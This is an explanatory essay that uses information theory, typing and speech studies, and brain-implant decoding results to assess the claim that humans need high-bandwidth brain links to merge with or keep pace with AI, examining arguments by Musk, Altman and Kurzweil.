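# Human information throughput and the bandwidth argument for merging with AI

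## The merger argument and the units it is measured in

According to the bandwidth argument for merging with AI, people could keep pace with AI systems if a device in the brain let them exchange information with machines much faster than speech or typing allows. A merger here means a lasting two-way link through which a brain and an AI system would work as one agent. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, is the best-known advocate. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has also backed the idea by investing in a laboratory named Merge Labs in January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises devices that will connect with the brain "at much higher bandwidth".

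The main objection comes from measurements of behaviour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) surveyed most of a century of these measurements and concluded that human information throughput is only about ten bits per second, whether people are typing, memorising cards or playing video games. Individual estimates in the survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

The first system that Neuralink unveiled had up to 3,072 electrodes, according to Scientific American, and a fast typist conveys about ten bits per second. The electrode count describes how much brain activity a device can pick up, while the typist's rate describes how much a person decides, so comparing the two doesn't show that the fingers are holding the brain back. The dispute is about whether picking up more brain activity would increase how much a person decides, and stating it properly takes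 some information theory.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the information a person gains on learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. In the parlour game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of a thing and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. A well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities and so yields one bit, which means twenty questions can separate 2²⁰ items, or 1,048,576. Zheng and Meister reason that if the guesser wins routinely, the thinker must have been able to pick from about a million things in the few seconds allowed, a rate of ten bits per second or less.

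That is a loose estimate, because people think of dogs more often than of barometers, and a guesser who knows this needs fewer questions. Entropy corrects for uneven odds. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which of several possible events will happen:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a, and the sum runs over all possible actions. If a person presses each key on a four-key pad a quarter of the time, the entropy is 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits per press, the same as the answers to two yes/no questions. If the person favours one key, so that the probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the entropy falls to 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. If the person always presses the same key, the entropy is zero.

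Entropy alone cannot tell a skilled performance from a cat on the keyboard. Random presses on four keys have the full 2 bits of entropy and convey nothing. What is missing is some connection between the presses and whatever they are supposed to respond to, and mutual information supplies it:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

C stands for the context, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once an observer knows the context. Suppose a lamp sits above each of the four keys, the lamps light equally often in random order, and a person is asked to press the key under the lit lamp. If the person never errs, an observer who can see the lamps can predict every press, so H(A|C) is zero and each press conveys 2 bits. If the person ignores the lamps and presses at random, H(A|C) is 2 bits and each press conveys no information.

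In an intermediate case, nine presses in ten are right and the errors fall evenly on the three wrong keys. Then H(A|C) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 4.907, or about 0.63 bits, and each press conveys about 1.37 bits. An error rate of one in ten removes nearly a third of the information because nothing shows which presses are wrong. At three presses a second, the person's rate drops from 6 bits per second to about 4.1.

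If the lamps light in a fixed order, left to right and round again, anyone who has watched one round can predict every later press, so those presses carry no information, however fast they come. Information is therefore measured by how uncertain an observer is about what comes next, given what came before. A letter of English prose carries much less information than a random letter of the alphabet because the preceding letters make it partly predictable.

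### Which differences count

The entropy of one second of behaviour can be made arbitrarily large by measuring the behaviour more finely. Zheng and Meister give the example of a person scratching a toe. Measuring the movement in microns instead of centimetres greatly increases the number of distinguishable actions, and therefore the entropy, even though the movement itself is the same.

Their solution is to give the person a task. In copy-typing, pressing two different keys counts as two different actions, but holding a key for 91 milliseconds counts as the same action as holding it for 92, because the text is the same. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, applies the same rule to a harder keystroke, a blink between letters and a stray muscle twitch, which add no information because they don't change the text. Throughput is then the number of bits per second by which a person's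 choices determine the outcome of a task.

Estimates of throughput depend on the task. Listeners care about differences in the force and timing of a pianist's keystrokes, so a fair count for piano playing would have to include variation that a count for typing ignores. Zheng and Meister concede that throughput would be hard even to define for some activities, such as dancing and dreaming. Where it can be defined, they think many of the figures are accurate to within a factor of two in either direction, which is close enough for a dispute over quantities that differ by factors of thousands or millions.

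The throughput figure of ten bits per second excludes other brain activity by design, so pointing to that activity does not refute it. For the same reason, the figure does not rule out faster processing in the brain.

### Capacity and ordinary use

Most people convey far less than ten bits per second most of the time, for example when they send three text messages an hour. Engineers distinguish a channel's actual rate from its capacity, which is the highest rate of mutual information that any choice of input could produce. A typist copying a page of one repeated letter conveys almost nothing, however fast she types, because the page has no entropy. To approach capacity, she needs legible handwriting to copy in a language she has practised, good light and, according to Zheng and Meister, an ergonomic chair.

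Advocates of the merger argument hold that people could express much more if they had the means. This is a claim about capacity, so average behaviour has little bearing on it. The useful evidence comes from professionals and from competitors under pressure, who have strong reasons to go as fast as they can.

Typing passes information through the eyes, brain, fingers and keyboard, and the stage with the lowest capacity limits the overall rate. Even a record typing speed does not show which stage that is.

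### Three things called bandwidth

A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, delivers signals to it, or does both. Ashlee Vance, in *The Merge*, describes the operation on Noland Arbaugh, a paralysed man who in January 2024 became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. A surgeon removed a circular piece of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads studded with electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, which lets Arbaugh move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Other devices lie on the surface of the brain without piercing it. A device delivers a signal by passing a small current through its electrodes, which alters the activity of nearby neurons.

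People in this field use "bandwidth" for at least three quantities. Engineers usually mean interface bandwidth, the amount of neural signal per second that a device can record or deliver, whether or not the person can use it. According to Neuralink, the 1,024 electrodes in its N1 implant, each sampled 20,000 times a second at a resolution of 10 bits, produce about 200 megabits per second. The implant can send only about one megabit per second wirelessly, so the data must be reduced about two-hundredfold before transmission. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder of Merge Labs, also means interface bandwidth when he explains the choice of ultrasound over electrodes in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* by saying that the aim is to interface with the brain "at larger bandwidth".

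Decodable information is the part of a recorded signal from which a computer can tell one brain state from another. It can be far lower than the interface's bandwidth, as an experiment with a surface implant shows. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025) describes a device that can record from up to 1,024 of its electrodes at once and has a radio link of 108 megabits per second. The researchers laid it over a monkey's visual cortex and showed the animal striped patterns at random angles for 50 milliseconds each. They then trained a neural network to identify, from the recordings, which of 36 bins each pattern's angle fell into.

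A perfect decoder would have extracted log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, from each pattern. The actual decoder extracted 2.27 bits, calculated with the same mutual information formula that applies to the four keys. At twenty patterns a second, that makes 45 bits per second. The device recorded 256 channels at 33,900 samples a second and 10 bits a sample, or about 87 million bits per second, so the team recovered roughly one bit about the angle for every two million recorded. The rest was not all noise, because the decoder estimated only the angle, and in other sessions the positions of dots on the screen could also be decoded from the same implant.

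The preprint *SONIC* reports a higher figure, more than 200 bits per second, from sheep. Researchers played the animals rapid sequences of pure tones and decoded the tones from the auditory cortex. Paradromics, the company whose implant made the recordings, explains the score as the mutual information between the sounds presented and the sounds predicted. *SONIC* notes that this rate exceeds the information content of human speech. That comparison is fair as a claim about the hardware, since an implant with so much spare capacity need not be what slows a speaker down. But the experimenters chose the tones, and the sheep only heard them. The same limitation applies to the monkey and its stripes, so neither result shows how fast an animal or a person could send a message of its own.

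That last quantity is throughput. When a person sends a message through an implant, the computer cannot decode more than the device records, and the person cannot convey more than the computer decodes. More electrodes therefore raise an upper bound on throughput, but Jiang points to one reason why throughput itself may not rise as much. A decoder can pick up a word that was only one of several candidates in the speaker's mind, or a movement that the person prepared and then called off. These signals become communication only when the person selects and confirms them, which takes time.

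A company can still have good reasons to build an implant with ten times as many channels, even if its users never exceed ten bits per second. The neural activity that reflects an intention is noisy and scattered across many neurons, so, as Jiang also notes, reliably recovering even a slow stream of intentions may require a far faster stream of recordings.

### The argument in four premises

Advocates seldom lay the merger argument out in full. To reach its conclusion it needs something like this:

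1. AI systems communicate far faster than people do.
2. Hands and mouth are what limit human communication; thought itself runs much faster.
3. A direct link between brain and machine would remove that limit.
4. Removing it would keep people competitive with AI systems, or in control of them.

Not everyone who funds brain implants is committed to all four. OpenAI says that technology becomes more useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent", which could be true even if no such method ever let anyone keep up with an AI system.

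Both sides agree that machines are fast. Zheng and Meister note that computer programs compete fairly with people at the video game StarCraft only when the programs are limited to a rate of actions that humans can sustain. They also expect machines to work at thousands of bits per second in places, such as roads, where people now manage ten.

Measurements of behaviour help to test premise 2. Jiang describes the underlying picture as a high-speed brain coupled to slow bodily peripherals. If the fingers are the bottleneck, people should be much faster at tasks that hardly involve them, which is why it is useful to compare typing with speech, and both with memorising or recognising things at a glance. Experiments on aimed movements and on doing two tasks at once help to locate the limit more exactly. However, such evidence cannot quite settle the premise, because every one of these measurements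 ends with a person reporting something through an ordinary body. Jiang accepts that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist behind the report, though how fast it would be is an empirical question.

Whether a link would remove the limit depends on where the limit is, since an implant can bypass the hands but not the person's own choosing. Jiang calls the assumption that human communication will scale directly with the capacity of the interface the "BCI I/O myth", and expects large gains at first, from bypassing damaged nerves, then diminishing returns. The direct test is how well people already type, speak or steer a cursor through an implant. Most of them have paralysis, so assessing the case for a merger means comparing them with healthy typists and speakers, as well as measuring how much ability they have regained. A two-way link must also deliver information, so reading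 and listening speeds matter too. An advocate can answer these points by proposing a link that joins brain and machine below the level of deliberate choice, much as nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain. Throughput in deliberate tasks would then be the wrong measure, and the best evidence would come from people in whom surgeons have cut those fibres.

Premise 4 could fail even if the earlier premises held. A link that made people ten times faster would bring them to about a hundred bits per second, which may or may not matter against a machine working at many thousands. People also may not need the speed, since the head of a large organisation can redirect it with one sentence. One way to test this is to measure how much time people who direct AI agents spend giving instructions, and how much they spend reading the results and deciding what to do. Staying competitive may require more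 speed than staying in control, because competing depends on how much a person can get done, whereas control can depend on a single yes or no, provided that the person understands the question.

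## Elon Musk's case for a faster link to AI

Musk has argued publicly for merging with AI since at least 2018, and his interviews together supply all four premises. In September of that year he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that merging was probably the best outcome possible for people: "If you can't beat it, join it." According to the transcript from The Singju Post, he said Neuralink's purpose was to build a high-bandwidth interface to the brain, because "we have a bandwidth problem" and fingers are too slow. He said smartphones had made the problem worse because people now typed with their thumbs instead of ten fingers. He called the flow of information between a person and a phone a "tiny straw" that had to become a giant river.

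Merging with AI was Musk's fallback. He told Rogan that he had spent years trying to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, without success, and that AI would now certainly be outside human control. Later in 2018, Axios reported in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* that he thought Neuralink could achieve a symbiosis with AI in about a decade, or around 2028.

Musk gave his best-known numbers in an August 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He said people average less than one bit per second over a day, while an AI system could communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second. He argued that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for a person to produce a few words, and that talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree" for it. He expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit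 (a million bits) per second within five years.

Musk made the case again on Chinese state television on 23 September 2026, when the interviewer asked which new fields would join his list of priorities over the next ten years and he chose biological enhancement. The broadcaster's finance arm, 央视财经 (CCTV Finance, 2026), published a transcript with his answers in Chinese. He puts peak human bandwidth at only about 100 bits per second. He says input is much higher because of vision, perhaps one megabit per second or several, though this is disputed. He also says that computers exchange a trillion bits per second, and that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment between people and machines. (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want.) He repeated the tree comparison too, which is missing from the published transcript but was reported in a news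 flash by 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily, 2026) that evening.

### Checking the arithmetic

In 2024, Musk argued that people communicate at less than one bit per second on average, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. A token is the unit in which language models read and write text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Musk's calculation wrongly treats a token as one bit. English carries about one bit per letter, so a four-letter token carries about four bits, and a person who communicated 80,000 tokens a day would average nearly four bits per second.

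The conclusion is still roughly right, because people say much less than that. Someone who speaks 12,000 to 16,000 words a day, at five bits a word, produces 60,000 to 80,000 bits, or an average of 0.7 to 0.9 bits per second over 24 hours. That is only slightly below one bit per second, which a talkative person who also writes a lot of email would reach at 17,280 words a day.

The daily average of 0.93 bits per second cannot show that speech is too slow a channel. It is the product of how fast people speak and how much of the day they spend speaking. At 150 words a minute, a speaker conveys about 12.5 bits per second, but 16,000 words take only 107 minutes at that pace, or 7.4% of the day, which brings the average down to 0.93. The figure is low almost entirely because people are silent for more than 22 hours a day. If the same person sent the same 16,000 words through a link ten times as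 fast, the job would take 11 minutes and the daily average would not change.

People already have plenty of unused capacity for communicating with their machines. Anyone who badly needed to tell a computer more could talk to it for eight hours a day, which would more than quadruple the total. This weakens a possible reply from advocates, that people say little to their machines because saying it is slow, though a faster link might still lead them to say much more.

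The peak of 100 bits per second that Musk gave in 2026 is a better basis for the argument because it is a claim about capacity. It is about ten times Zheng and Meister's central figure and twice the top of their range. A person speaking at that rate would say twenty words a second. Musk did not explain where the number came from, but he may have been counting the bits needed to store speech. A computer that saves speech as plain text, at eight bits a letter, uses 100 bits for every second of talk at 150 words a minute, though most of those bits are redundant.

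In 2024, Musk compared a person's average output over a day, which includes idle time, with a trillion bits per second, which is the maximum capacity of a very fast connection between computers. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second conveys about 400 bits per second by the measure that gives a speaker 12.5. That is still some thirty times faster, and a company can run thousands of copies at once and let them exchange files and numerical data as well as text. So machines do communicate faster than people, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what they are communicating.

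If a terabit per second is the right comparison, the megabit link Musk proposes would still leave people far slower than machines. A machine at a trillion bits per second is a hundred billion times faster than a person at ten. If ordinary speech were slowed by that factor, a listener would wait about 1,300 years for each word. A megabit link would be a huge improvement, but the listener would still wait four and a half days.

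Boredom is a doubtful worry, since computers have always waited for slow users and do other work in the meantime. A more serious version of Musk's point is that if consulting a person takes very long by a machine's standards, developers will be tempted to let machines make most decisions without human input. A faster link would reduce that temptation only if most of the delay comes from the link rather than from the person's deliberation.

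### The megabit forecast

Musk based his forecast on Neuralink's first patient, whose cursor control he described as twice the world record even though only 10 to 15% of the electrodes were working. He reasoned that many more electrodes and better signal processing would improve this performance by orders of magnitude.

Whether this forecast is plausible depends on which bandwidth he meant. If he meant the interface's bandwidth, the forecast had already come true when he made it, because the N1 implant's radio sends about a megabit per second. But he described the megabit as faster than any human could communicate by typing or speaking, so he was forecasting human throughput. At five bits a word, a megabit per second is 200,000 words, or roughly two novels, every second. It is unclear how adding electrodes would let a person compose text that fast.

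Another prediction Musk made in the same interview is easier to defend. Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, quotes him as confident that someone with an implant would outperform a professional video-game player within a year or two, "because the reaction time would be faster". Reaction time is a delay, which is different from bandwidth. A signal that skips the nerves and muscles of the arm can reach the computer sooner even if it contains no more information. Winning this way would show that the body adds a lag, which nobody disputes, but it would not show whether the body also limits how many decisions a person can make per second.

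### What the speed is for

Musk gives several reasons for wanting a faster link, and he moves freely between them. They call for different speeds, and some might not depend on speed at all.

The most modest argument is convenience. A phone already gives its owner a nearly perfect memory and an answer to almost any question, which is why Musk told Rogan that people are cyborgs without realising it. A quicker connection would very likely make the phone more useful, though some of the gain requires no surgery. Dictating at 150 words a minute is nearly four times faster than typing with thumbs at 40. Convenience also gives no reason to think that people without implants are in danger.

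Musk also argues that people need a faster link to AI to stay competitive. Fortune (2022) quotes him as saying that people "will be left behind" even if AI is benign, but that with a brain-machine interface they could go along for the ride. In the Axios interview, he compared humanity's prospects to those of gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small parts of a world dominated by more intelligent humans. He also wanted to spread intelligence widely so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize digital intelligence. He told Rogan that cost would not be an obstacle because people would earn so much more after getting the implant.

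In Musk's picture, the AI supplies most of the added intelligence, but a person without an implant can use the same AI through a phone. The implant gives its owner an advantage only to the extent that giving instructions and taking in answers slows the phone user down. A company with a monopoly on the AI can raise the price or withdraw the service, however fast the link is.

Musk's most ambitious claim is that a fast enough link to AI would keep human desires in control. He describes the mind as having layers. The limbic system is the primitive part that produces desires for food and sex. The cortex, which is much more intelligent, thinks and plans, but spends most of its effort satisfying the limbic system. Phones and computers form a third, or "tertiary", layer. He argues that if AI became part of that layer, with enough bandwidth to the cortex to keep it from acting independently, human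 desires would still direct the whole system. With billions of people connected, the future would reflect "the sum of human will". In 2024 he suggested that the role of people might be to supply will, or purpose.

Neuroscientists have largely abandoned the idea of a reptilian core with more intelligent layers on top, but the argument doesn't depend on that anatomy. The bigger problem is that it also supports the opposite conclusion. A craving for something sweet is a very simple message, yet on Musk's account a far more intelligent system spends much of its life acting on such messages. If a limbic system can direct a cortex that way, people might be able to direct an AI system with a few words, as long as the system is disposed to serve them. Musk's best answer is that the parts of a brain are densely connected and constantly influence each other, so the cortex has no opportunity to diverge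 from the rest of the brain. That answer has some force, but it changes the proposal from a faster way of giving orders to a continuous connection that works without them.

In his 2026 remark about alignment, Musk began by supposing that the AI is friendly and willing to serve, so the problem he had in mind was one of understanding. A willing assistant still has to find out what a person wants, and it would plausibly do better with more detail and quicker corrections. A faster link would help much less with a system that understands its instructions but pursues something else. Fortune also objects that a two-way implant that lets people influence a superintelligent machine could just as easily let the machine control them.

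Musk's remaining reason has little to do with AI. He told Fridman that implants would let people communicate with one another ten, a hundred or a thousand times faster, provided both had one, since otherwise the listener could not absorb the signals. He asked Fridman to imagine how agonising conversation would be at a tenth of its normal speed, and then to imagine it ten times faster than normal. He also pointed out that he listens to podcasts at up to double speed. The inference is shaky, because such slow speech is agonising when the listener has capacity to spare, but that doesn't show there is enough for a thousandfold increase.

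Musk's point about accuracy was better. A speaker has to guess at the listener's state of mind, compress an idea into a few syllables, and hope the listener reconstructs something similar, so much of the idea gets lost. A link that lost less would be worth having even if it were no faster than talking. However, the same idea presumably takes a different form in different brains, so a device would have to translate between them, and Musk did not say how.

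### The case for squeezing thoughts into words

Musk also gave an argument in favour of this compression. People who can say only a few things have to work out which matter most, and that effort may improve their thinking. He thought a higher data rate would probably make people far more verbose, and he compared this to software. His first computer had eight kilobytes of memory, so he thought about every byte, whereas a phone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes, most of it fluff. He added that people still prefer the computer with more memory.

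He concedes more here than he seemed to notice. The app takes up several megabytes, or tens of millions of bits, to display an eleven-character message. If extra bandwidth between people and machines fills up in the same way, the devices will carry far more data, but people will settle no more questions per second than before. Computer users tolerate the fluff because memory is cheap and nobody has to read it, whereas somebody would have to spend limited attention on a verbose colleague's thoughts.

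Musk also observed that a single well-chosen word can replace ten simple ones, and that an internet meme conveys a whole structure of ideas to anyone who already knows the template. He treated this as a higher effective bit rate, though strictly the listener supplies most of the content from memory and the speaker only indicates which memory to use. His observation suggests that people can also get more out of a slow channel if the listener already knows a great deal. An AI system that has worked with someone for years could act on a hint that would mean nothing to a stranger, and as AI gets better at this, people will need less bandwidth to be understood. OpenAI is counting on something like this at Merge Labs, where it expects AI to interpret people's intent from "limited and noisy signals".

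Zheng and Meister deny that people think much faster than they can express their thoughts, and call the impression that people do "the Musk illusion".

### Other advocates

Some people favour a merger for reasons other than bandwidth. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported one in *The Merge* (2017), an essay whose title Vance later used. The essay never mentions data rates. It argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so it would be better for people and machines to form one team whose members care about one another. Altman thought a merge was probably the best case for humanity and could take many forms. People might plug electrodes into their brains, or they might "just become really close friends with a chatbot".

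If friendship with a chatbot counts as merging, a limit of ten bits per second is no obstacle, because speech and typing are fast enough. It is less certain that close contact would lead to shared interests, and Altman's own evidence on this point is not entirely reassuring. He held that the merge had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were shaping what people did and felt, and he admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him to do. These systems gained their influence through an ordinary screen, so people who worry about losing control to machines might conclude that it could happen even over a slow connection.

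Altman has since softened his language more than his idea. In a 2025 essay quoted by TechRadar, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". According to The Nation (2026), he posted on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment and elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

He is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. The company promises higher bandwidth, but its founders want it for a different purpose. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that people will need a way to use very capable AI to become more imaginative and creative and to understand things better, and that a device for this matters as much as the AI itself. Sumner Norman, a scientist and co-founder, argues that a device that reaches only one part of the brain cannot be enough, because the brain handles everything a person perceives and does. Existing electrodes reach a few millimetres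 into the brain, whereas ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of tissue and still resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre. Merge Labs wants to add proteins to neurons that would make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. No current gene therapy could spread such proteins widely enough through the brain, and Blania expects the work to take many years.

This claim is harder to test than Musk's version. Typing speeds are weak evidence of whether a device could enrich someone's imagination, and nobody has specified how much more imaginative a user should become or how to measure it.

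The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast a merger with AI long before Neuralink existed, and his argument starts from the growth of computing. His article in Scientific American plots how much computing speed $1,000 could buy, using 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. In an interview with Qualcomm (2012), he predicted that by 2045 the world would be changing too quickly for people to follow unless they enhanced their intelligence with AI. By then, the non-biological part of human intelligence would be a billion times greater than the biological part.

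If so, a slow biological part would hardly reduce what the combined system could do, since almost all of the thinking would happen outside it. Kurzweil can therefore accept the ten-bit ceiling more easily than Musk can. But he has to explain why a person who contributes a billionth of the intelligence, through such a narrow channel, would be keeping up with events rather than just being part of a system that does. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* raises a similar worry about people losing their collective grasp on the world, and also suggests fusing people with machines to prevent it.

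Neuralink describes a more modest aim on its website than Musk does. It wants to build a general-purpose brain interface that will "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs today and unlock human potential tomorrow". It does not mention AI there, and it is recruiting people with quadriplegia for a medical trial. Musk told Fridman that brain surgery can never be perfectly safe, so it makes sense to begin with the patients who have most to gain, and to consider healthy people only once thousands of users have lived with the device for years. He still wants to give people with paralysis a higher rate of communication than anyone has now.

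## How typing and speech give an estimate of ten bits per second

The best-known calculation of the ten-bit figure fits on one line. An advanced typist copying a handwritten page manages about 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. Zheng and Meister take English to carry about one bit per character, so the typist's throughput is:

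2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typing speed can be checked with a stopwatch, but the information per keystroke is less obvious because it depends on how predictable the next character is. After "th", for example, "e" is much more likely than "q". Zheng and Meister give the example of "the next let…", which nearly all readers can complete. Treating every key as equally likely ignores this predictability and gives an estimate that is far too high. With 27 keys (the letters and the space bar), each keystroke would carry log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, for a total of nearly 48 bits per second at ten keystrokes per second. With 64 keys, the estimate would rise to 60 bits per second, even if the typist copied the same page at the same speed.

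### Shannon's guessing game

The figure of one bit per letter comes from *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, a 1951 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon began with tables of letter frequencies. If all 26 letters were equally common, each would carry 4.70 bits. Some letters, such as E, are far more common than others, such as Z, and accounting for this lowers the figure to 4.14 bits. Knowing the preceding letter lowers it to 3.56 bits, and knowing the preceding two lowers it to about 3.3. Shannon had no tables for longer strings, but much of what makes English predictable, such as grammar, stock phrases and the subject under discussion, extends over far more than three letters.

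He used people in place of tables, because anyone who speaks a language knows a lot about its statistics without being able to state them. He had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space counting as a 27th letter. After each guess, the person learned the right letter and went on to the next. In one passage of 129 letters, the guesser got 89 right, or 69%. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

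Shannon pointed out that if the experimenter then replaces every correctly guessed letter with a dash, an identical twin of the guesser could still restore the passage. The twin would make the same guesses, take each dash to mean the guess was right, and copy out the letters that the first guesser had missed. The letters that a good guesser gets right therefore add very little information.

To measure this, Shannon had the guesser keep trying until they got each character right, and recorded the number of attempts. In a passage of 102 characters, 79 took one attempt, eight took two, and fifteen took more. These counts form a string of numbers, most of them ones. An identical twin who would make the same guesses could use the numbers to recover the text, so the text has no more entropy than the numbers. For this passage, the entropy formula gives about 1.4 bits per number.

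Shannon's main experiment used a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, along with a test in which the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i attempts, the entropy per letter, H, lies between two limits:

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper limit is the entropy of the attempt numbers. It is usually too high because it combines easy and hard letters, although a reader can often tell in advance which letters will be easy. The lower limit is the entropy the text would have if it were as predictable as the guesses allow. With 100 letters known, the guesser needed one attempt for 80% of letters and two attempts for 7%. The formula treats the difference, 73%, as letters the guesser was certain of, and the others as choices between equally likely candidates. The limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits, and Shannon concluded that the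 entropy of ordinary literary English was "of the order of one bit per letter".

This widely used number is based on little data. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, point out that Shannon used only one guesser, and they repeated the game with paid volunteers online. According to *Information Theory and Language*, 683 people made more than 100,000 guesses, which put the entropy at about 1.4 bits per character. Using only the trials with the best guessing lowered it to about 1.22 bits. At ten keystrokes a second, the typist would then produce about 14 or 12 bits per second.

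### Why random letters slow a typist down

According to Zheng and Meister, a typist's speed "drops precipitously" when she copies random letters instead of prose, and they infer that expert typists depend on the redundancy of English. If the fingers alone limited her speed, she would still make ten keystrokes a second, and at 4.7 bits per random letter her throughput would rise to 47 bits per second.

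If the same limit of ten bits per second applied to ordinary text and random letters, a typist would manage about two random letters a second. Zheng and Meister do not say how much typists slow down, so we can't tell from their account whether the drop matches this prediction. The slowdown could also have causes other than a limit in bits. A typist has typed "the" many thousands of times and "xqz" hardly ever. She can also read ordinary text a word at a time, but has to look at and remember each random letter separately. The slowdown is therefore good evidence that typing ten keystrokes a second depends on familiar material, but weaker evidence that a typist's brain has a fixed limit in bits per second.

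### What language models say about English

Language models improve on Shannon's game by giving a probability for every possible next token, so researchers don't have to infer the guesser's uncertainty from the number of guesses. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, that token carried −log₂ p bits for the model. The average over a long text is the number of bits per token a computer would need to store the text using the model, and it sets an upper limit on the entropy.

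Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran this test with four models. Given 100 characters of context from web pages, the models produced results within Shannon's limits. With more context, the average kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Shannon had suspected this, noting that structure extending over paragraphs and chapters might make English still more redundant. Poetry was less predictable, and its average did seem to level off.

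How low the entropy goes is uncertain. Scheibner and colleagues consider the possibility that each text has something like an overall topic, which the model identifies more precisely as it processes more of the text. In that case, they argue, the entropy remaining once the topic is fixed must be less than half a bit per character. They also caution that differences between kinds of text may partly reflect the models' training data.

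*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes an estimate between these extremes that uses no language model. It is based on long-form English prose in Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older books. The method counts which letters follow each string of letters and groups strings that give similar odds for the next letter. The result is 0.77 bits per character, which would put the typist at 7.7 bits per second. If the text's entropy were 0.5 bits per character, her rate would be 5 bits per second.

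The typist's result could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 bits per second, depending on who or what predicts the text. Someone studying what slows a typist down should probably use human guessers, because a typist cannot anticipate text as well as a language model trained on trillions of words. Someone measuring how much a machine learns from her typing should use that machine's predictions. By that measure, her throughput falls as AI improves, even if she types exactly as before, because the machine could have guessed more of her text.

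### Why estimates for speech run from 13 to 39

Typing may be an unfair test because fingers, unlike the voice, did not evolve for communication. Zheng and Meister put speech at 160 words a minute, the speed that guidelines recommend for narrating instructional presentations. At the same five characters a word and one bit a character, that is 13 bits per second, only a third more than typing. The recommended speed is one that listeners can follow comfortably, so it does not show how fast a person could speak.

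A much-cited study, *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019), gives a figure three times as high. The researchers recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages from nine language families. Each person read 15 texts aloud at a normal pace, after rehearsing them several times to avoid mistakes, and the texts had roughly the same meaning in every language. The researchers counted about 240,000 syllables using dictionary pronunciations, so "probably" counted as three syllables even if the speaker dropped one. Excluding pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, people spoke 6.63 syllables a second on average.

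Coupé and colleagues used large collections of written text to estimate how much information a syllable carries in each language. They calculated how uncertain an observer would be about a syllable after seeing the one before it in the same word. The results ranged from 4.8 bits per syllable in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, from the French research agency CNRS, compares five bits to a choice among 32 possible syllables and eight bits to a choice among 256. Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gave an average of 39 bits per second.

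Their main finding was that speakers of languages with more information in each syllable tend to speak more slowly, so languages differ less in bits per second than in syllables per second. Coupé and colleagues think this balance reflects limits on what speakers can plan and listeners can follow. If they are right, speech runs close to a mental limit, which counts against the idea that the mouth alone limits how fast people can convey information.

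The rate of 39 bits per second overestimates throughput, though, because the imagined observer knows so little. Someone who hears "the ship sank to the bottom of the" has little doubt about the next word. Coupé's method doesn't use the phrase and treats the next syllable as if it could begin any word in the language, with common words more likely than rare ones. The total therefore still includes much of the redundancy that Shannon's guessers exploited. Leaving out the longer pauses raises the rate further. Zheng and Meister include the figure in their survey but note that Coupé and his colleagues acknowledge the true rate is lower.

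Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to supply the missing context. From recordings of 1,469 English conversations held over Zoom, they took nearly 55,000 twelve-word stretches in which one speaker talked without interruption. The model, Open Llama 7B, calculated how surprising each word was given the preceding 128 tokens, which cover more than half a minute of speech. Automatic transcription software supplied the timing. The words carried 4.04 bits each on average, and the speakers produced 13.2 bits per second.

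This agrees almost exactly with the estimate for narration, but partly by luck, because conversation is faster and carries less information per word. Zheng and Meister's narrator says 160 words a minute at five bits each, while Bergey and DeDeo's two averages imply that people in conversation said nearly 200 words a minute at four bits each. More than a tenth of the words in conversation carry less than half a bit, and "um", "uh" and "like" alone make up 6% of the words.

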